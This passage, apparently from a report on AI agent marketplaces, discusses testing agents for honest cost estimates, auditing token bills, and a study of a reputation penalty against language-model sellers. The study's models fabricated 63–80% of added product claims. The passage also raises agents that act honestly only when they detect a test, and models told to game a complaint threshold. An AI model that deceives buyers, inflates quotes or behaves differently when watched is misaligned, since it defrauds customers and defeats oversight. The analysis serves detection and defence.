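A drop in the estimate shows that competition changed it, but not that the agent knew the lower figure was wrong. An agent that reads about four rivals might reason more optimistically. Its written reasoning can help show whether it knew. If the agent works out that a repair will take 800,000 tokens and then tells the buyer 400,000, it has made a false statement. Reasoning that contains only the lower figure doesn't prove the agent was honest, because the bidding plans that Zhu and colleagues collected left out considerations that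 had clearly changed the bids.

The test can fail in two other ways. A model may detect that it is being tested and give honest estimates only then. Requests copied from real tenders make the test harder to detect, and the ledger can show whether an agent behaves differently on real jobs. It does if it estimates well in tests but quotes low on real jobs by more than its errors and selection can explain. The operator may also lower the figure after the agent has produced it. Simple software can turn an honest estimate of $12 into a quote of $6, so the test has to go through the channel that sends real quotes, not straight to the model.

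### Checking the token count

Under metered billing, an operator can quote too few tokens to win the job and then bill for more than it used. If it quotes 400,000 tokens, uses 700,000 and reports 1 million, the buyer sees an overrun of 600,000, but 300,000 of those tokens were never used. The ledger would record this quote as inaccurate, but it would record a perfectly accurate quote if the operator had quoted 1 million, used 700,000 and billed for 1 million. A ledger that rewards accuracy therefore gives operators a reason to bill exactly what they quoted, even if they used less.

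The best protection is a usage count that does not come from the operator. The buyer can get one by having the agent run on the buyer's own account with the model provider, which then reports usage directly to the buyer. The buyer still has to trust the provider, but the provider did not compete for the job with a low estimate.

After delivery, the buyer can check the bill against the agent's record. An auditor with the full text can count its tokens if the provider publishes its method of dividing text, and can then use the number of rounds to calculate how much the agent reread. For example, if each of twenty rounds added 5,000 tokens and the agent reread all the earlier text each time, it read 1,050,000 tokens in total, so a bill for 1.6 million needs an explanation. The auditor must also check that the operator passed on the lower price for stored text, because the buyer can be overcharged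 even if the token count is correct.

Hidden reasoning is much harder to audit. Many providers bill for reasoning that they don't show, and it can be most of the bill. The time a reply took gives a rough upper limit on the reasoning it contains. If a model can't produce more than 100 tokens a second, a reply that took a minute can't contain 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Running jobs again can expose large exaggerations, but ordinary variation hides small ones. With a log standard deviation of a third between runs, the buyer would have to repeat about 190 jobs to detect bills that are 10% too high.

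A provider could also let an auditor check its hidden reasoning without revealing all of it. After each job, the provider would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the reasoning, so that any later change could be detected, and the auditor would then ask to see a few pieces chosen at random. If a fifth of the pieces did not exist, checking 20 random pieces would catch the provider 99% of the time. This method confirms only that the text exists, so a model that produced 10,000 tokens of pointless reasoning would still pass.

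### A reputation penalty for false claims

Checks change behavior only if they have consequences. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a penalty that a marketplace can apply when it can't verify sellers' claims. The sellers were language models that wrote product listings based on real catalogs. Each model knew some of its product's true attributes, saw its rivals' listings and could add claims of its own. Buyers preferred listings with more attractive attributes.

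Instructing the models to include only genuine attributes did not stop them from fabricating under competitive pressure, and fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% across the models. Yang and colleagues describe this as fabrication in a majority of listings, although they define the rate as the share of a seller's added claims that the product's record doesn't support. The prompts also contained conflicting instructions. One made beating competitors the model's only objective, and another included an instruction to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to cover the honesty instruction. The result is better evidence that conflicting instructions override an honesty instruction than that models lie whenever they compete.

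Of the other wordings, only a warning that false claims would bring complaints and a penalty did much better, and only for some models. Under the first kind of pressure, it cut fabrication to 48% for GPT-4.1-mini and 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the open models Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B remained at 72% and 81%.

The penalty, called CARP, relies on customers' complaints. Some misled customers complain, but so do some satisfied ones, by mistake. Each seller has a reputation r between 0 and 1, which recovers slowly by itself and falls in each round by

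c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ).

Here D is the share of customers who complain, τ is an allowance for false complaints (about 0.075 in the experiments), and c sets the strength of the penalty. A seller with a complaint rate of 5% therefore loses no reputation. If c is 0.5 and the complaint rate is 17.5%, a seller with a reputation of 0.8 loses 0.19, or almost one star out of five.

The factor with λ, which was about 3.6, makes the penalty heavier for sellers with good reputations. A seller with a reputation of 0.2 would lose only 0.09 for the same complaint rate. This is because customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so the same amount of lying produces fewer complaints. The marketplace can't observe this effect, and Yang and colleagues had to assume its strength.

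The allowance protected honest sellers, as intended. They kept all their sales under CARP, 96% under three standard reputation rules, 91% under a strong flat penalty, and 89% under CARP without the allowance. CARP also produced the least combined harm to misled customers and honest sellers for all four models.

#### With and without the reflection step

The sellers in that comparison also had a reflection step called SPARC. After a round in which a seller's reputation fell, the software added a short note to the seller's prompt with an instruction to reverse whatever it had changed in its last listing, on the grounds that the change was hurting it. The note did not mention honesty. In a version with memory, the note stayed for the rest of the run.

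To separate the effects, Yang and colleagues gave some sellers a note of similar length at the same moments, asking them only to review how they organized their work.

| Condition | Effect on fabrication |
|---|---|
| General note, no penalty | between 4 points higher and 2 points lower than with neither |
| General note and penalty | almost no further change |
| Reflection note with memory, and penalty | 17 to 62 points lower than with the general note and no penalty |

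The penalty alone hardly changed what the models wrote, even though it reduced their sales and their prompts showed their reputation falling. With the reflection step and memory, fabrication fell to 20% for Llama and 16% for Gemma. Without memory, the sellers went back to fabricating whenever their reputation recovered.

Yang and colleagues call the result self-interested honesty, because sellers that lost nothing by lying kept lying. That reading is only partly convincing because the note, unlike the general note, is an instruction to undo the last change. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the sellers cared about sales or just followed the instruction. It does show that a model may not connect a penalty with its cause unless something points it out.

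Explaining the rule in advance was not enough either. When the prompt stated in every round that false claims lead to complaints and lost sales, sellers under the penalty wrote about withdrawing a claim that had hurt them in between 27% and 69% of their explanations, but fabrication stayed near 50%. With the reflection step, fabrication fell to between 6% and 31%. A test for intent that relies on written reasoning has the same weakness, since these models described corrections more often than they made them.

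Operators control their agents' prompts, so a marketplace can't be sure that such a note will reach the model. The penalty can still protect buyers by reducing a dishonest seller's sales. It also worked against models told to exploit the allowance by keeping complaints just below the limit. They misjudged the limit, fabricated 47% to 77% of their added claims and lost reputation. A seller that calculated perfectly could mislead about 2% of customers without penalty. That share rose to about 9% when misled customers complained less often, and to 12.5% when false complaints were four times as common. The penalty failed completely only when complaints from misled customers became almost as rare as false ones.

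#### From product claims to cost quotes

A similar penalty could use overruns instead of complaints. Costs are easier to observe than the truth of a product claim, because every metered job ends with a bill, whereas most misled customers may never complain. The allowance would have to cover the overrun that selection produces even when the winner is honest, so it would need to be larger for jobs with more bidders. With a fixed allowance, honest agents would be penalized in tenders with many bidders, and dishonest ones would escape the penalty in tenders with few.

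Yang and colleagues suggest basing the allowance on the sellers with the fewest complaints, because they assume nearly honest sellers are the largest group. This method would fail for token forecasts if most agents underestimate, because the marketplace would treat the shared error as normal noise and allow it. The marketplace could avoid this by measuring the allowance on trial jobs, where it knows the cost and agents aren't competing.

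### Discarded identities

The simplest way around all these records is to open a new account. The dishonest operator in Karten and colleagues' used-car market replaced its accounts as soon as their reputation fell too low. Yang and colleagues did not test sellers that return under a new name. An AI agent can return within minutes with the same model, tools and instructions, so its operator loses only the value of the old account when its reputation is penalized.

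Starting again with a new account must cost an operator more than it gains before the ledger reveals its underquoting. If underquoting by 0.2 adds $1 of profit per job and detection takes 125 jobs, that gain is $125. The marketplace could require a deposit or have new accounts earn less for a period. If newcomers make $2.50 less per job for their first 50 jobs, a new account costs $125. Honest newcomers lose the same amount, however, and a marketplace that sets the cost too high protects established operators from competition.

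Making identities hard to replace is cheaper. The marketplace can keep the ledger under the operator's verified legal identity or payment account and list the agent's versions beneath it, so that a new version inherits part of the old record. An operator can still register another company or sell through someone else, so large jobs may need a deposit as well. For small jobs, the marketplace can limit how much work a new account takes on before its first results arrive. With a limit of ten jobs, an operator that quotes half its costs could be caught at about the time it asks for more work, but one that quotes 18% too little would not be.
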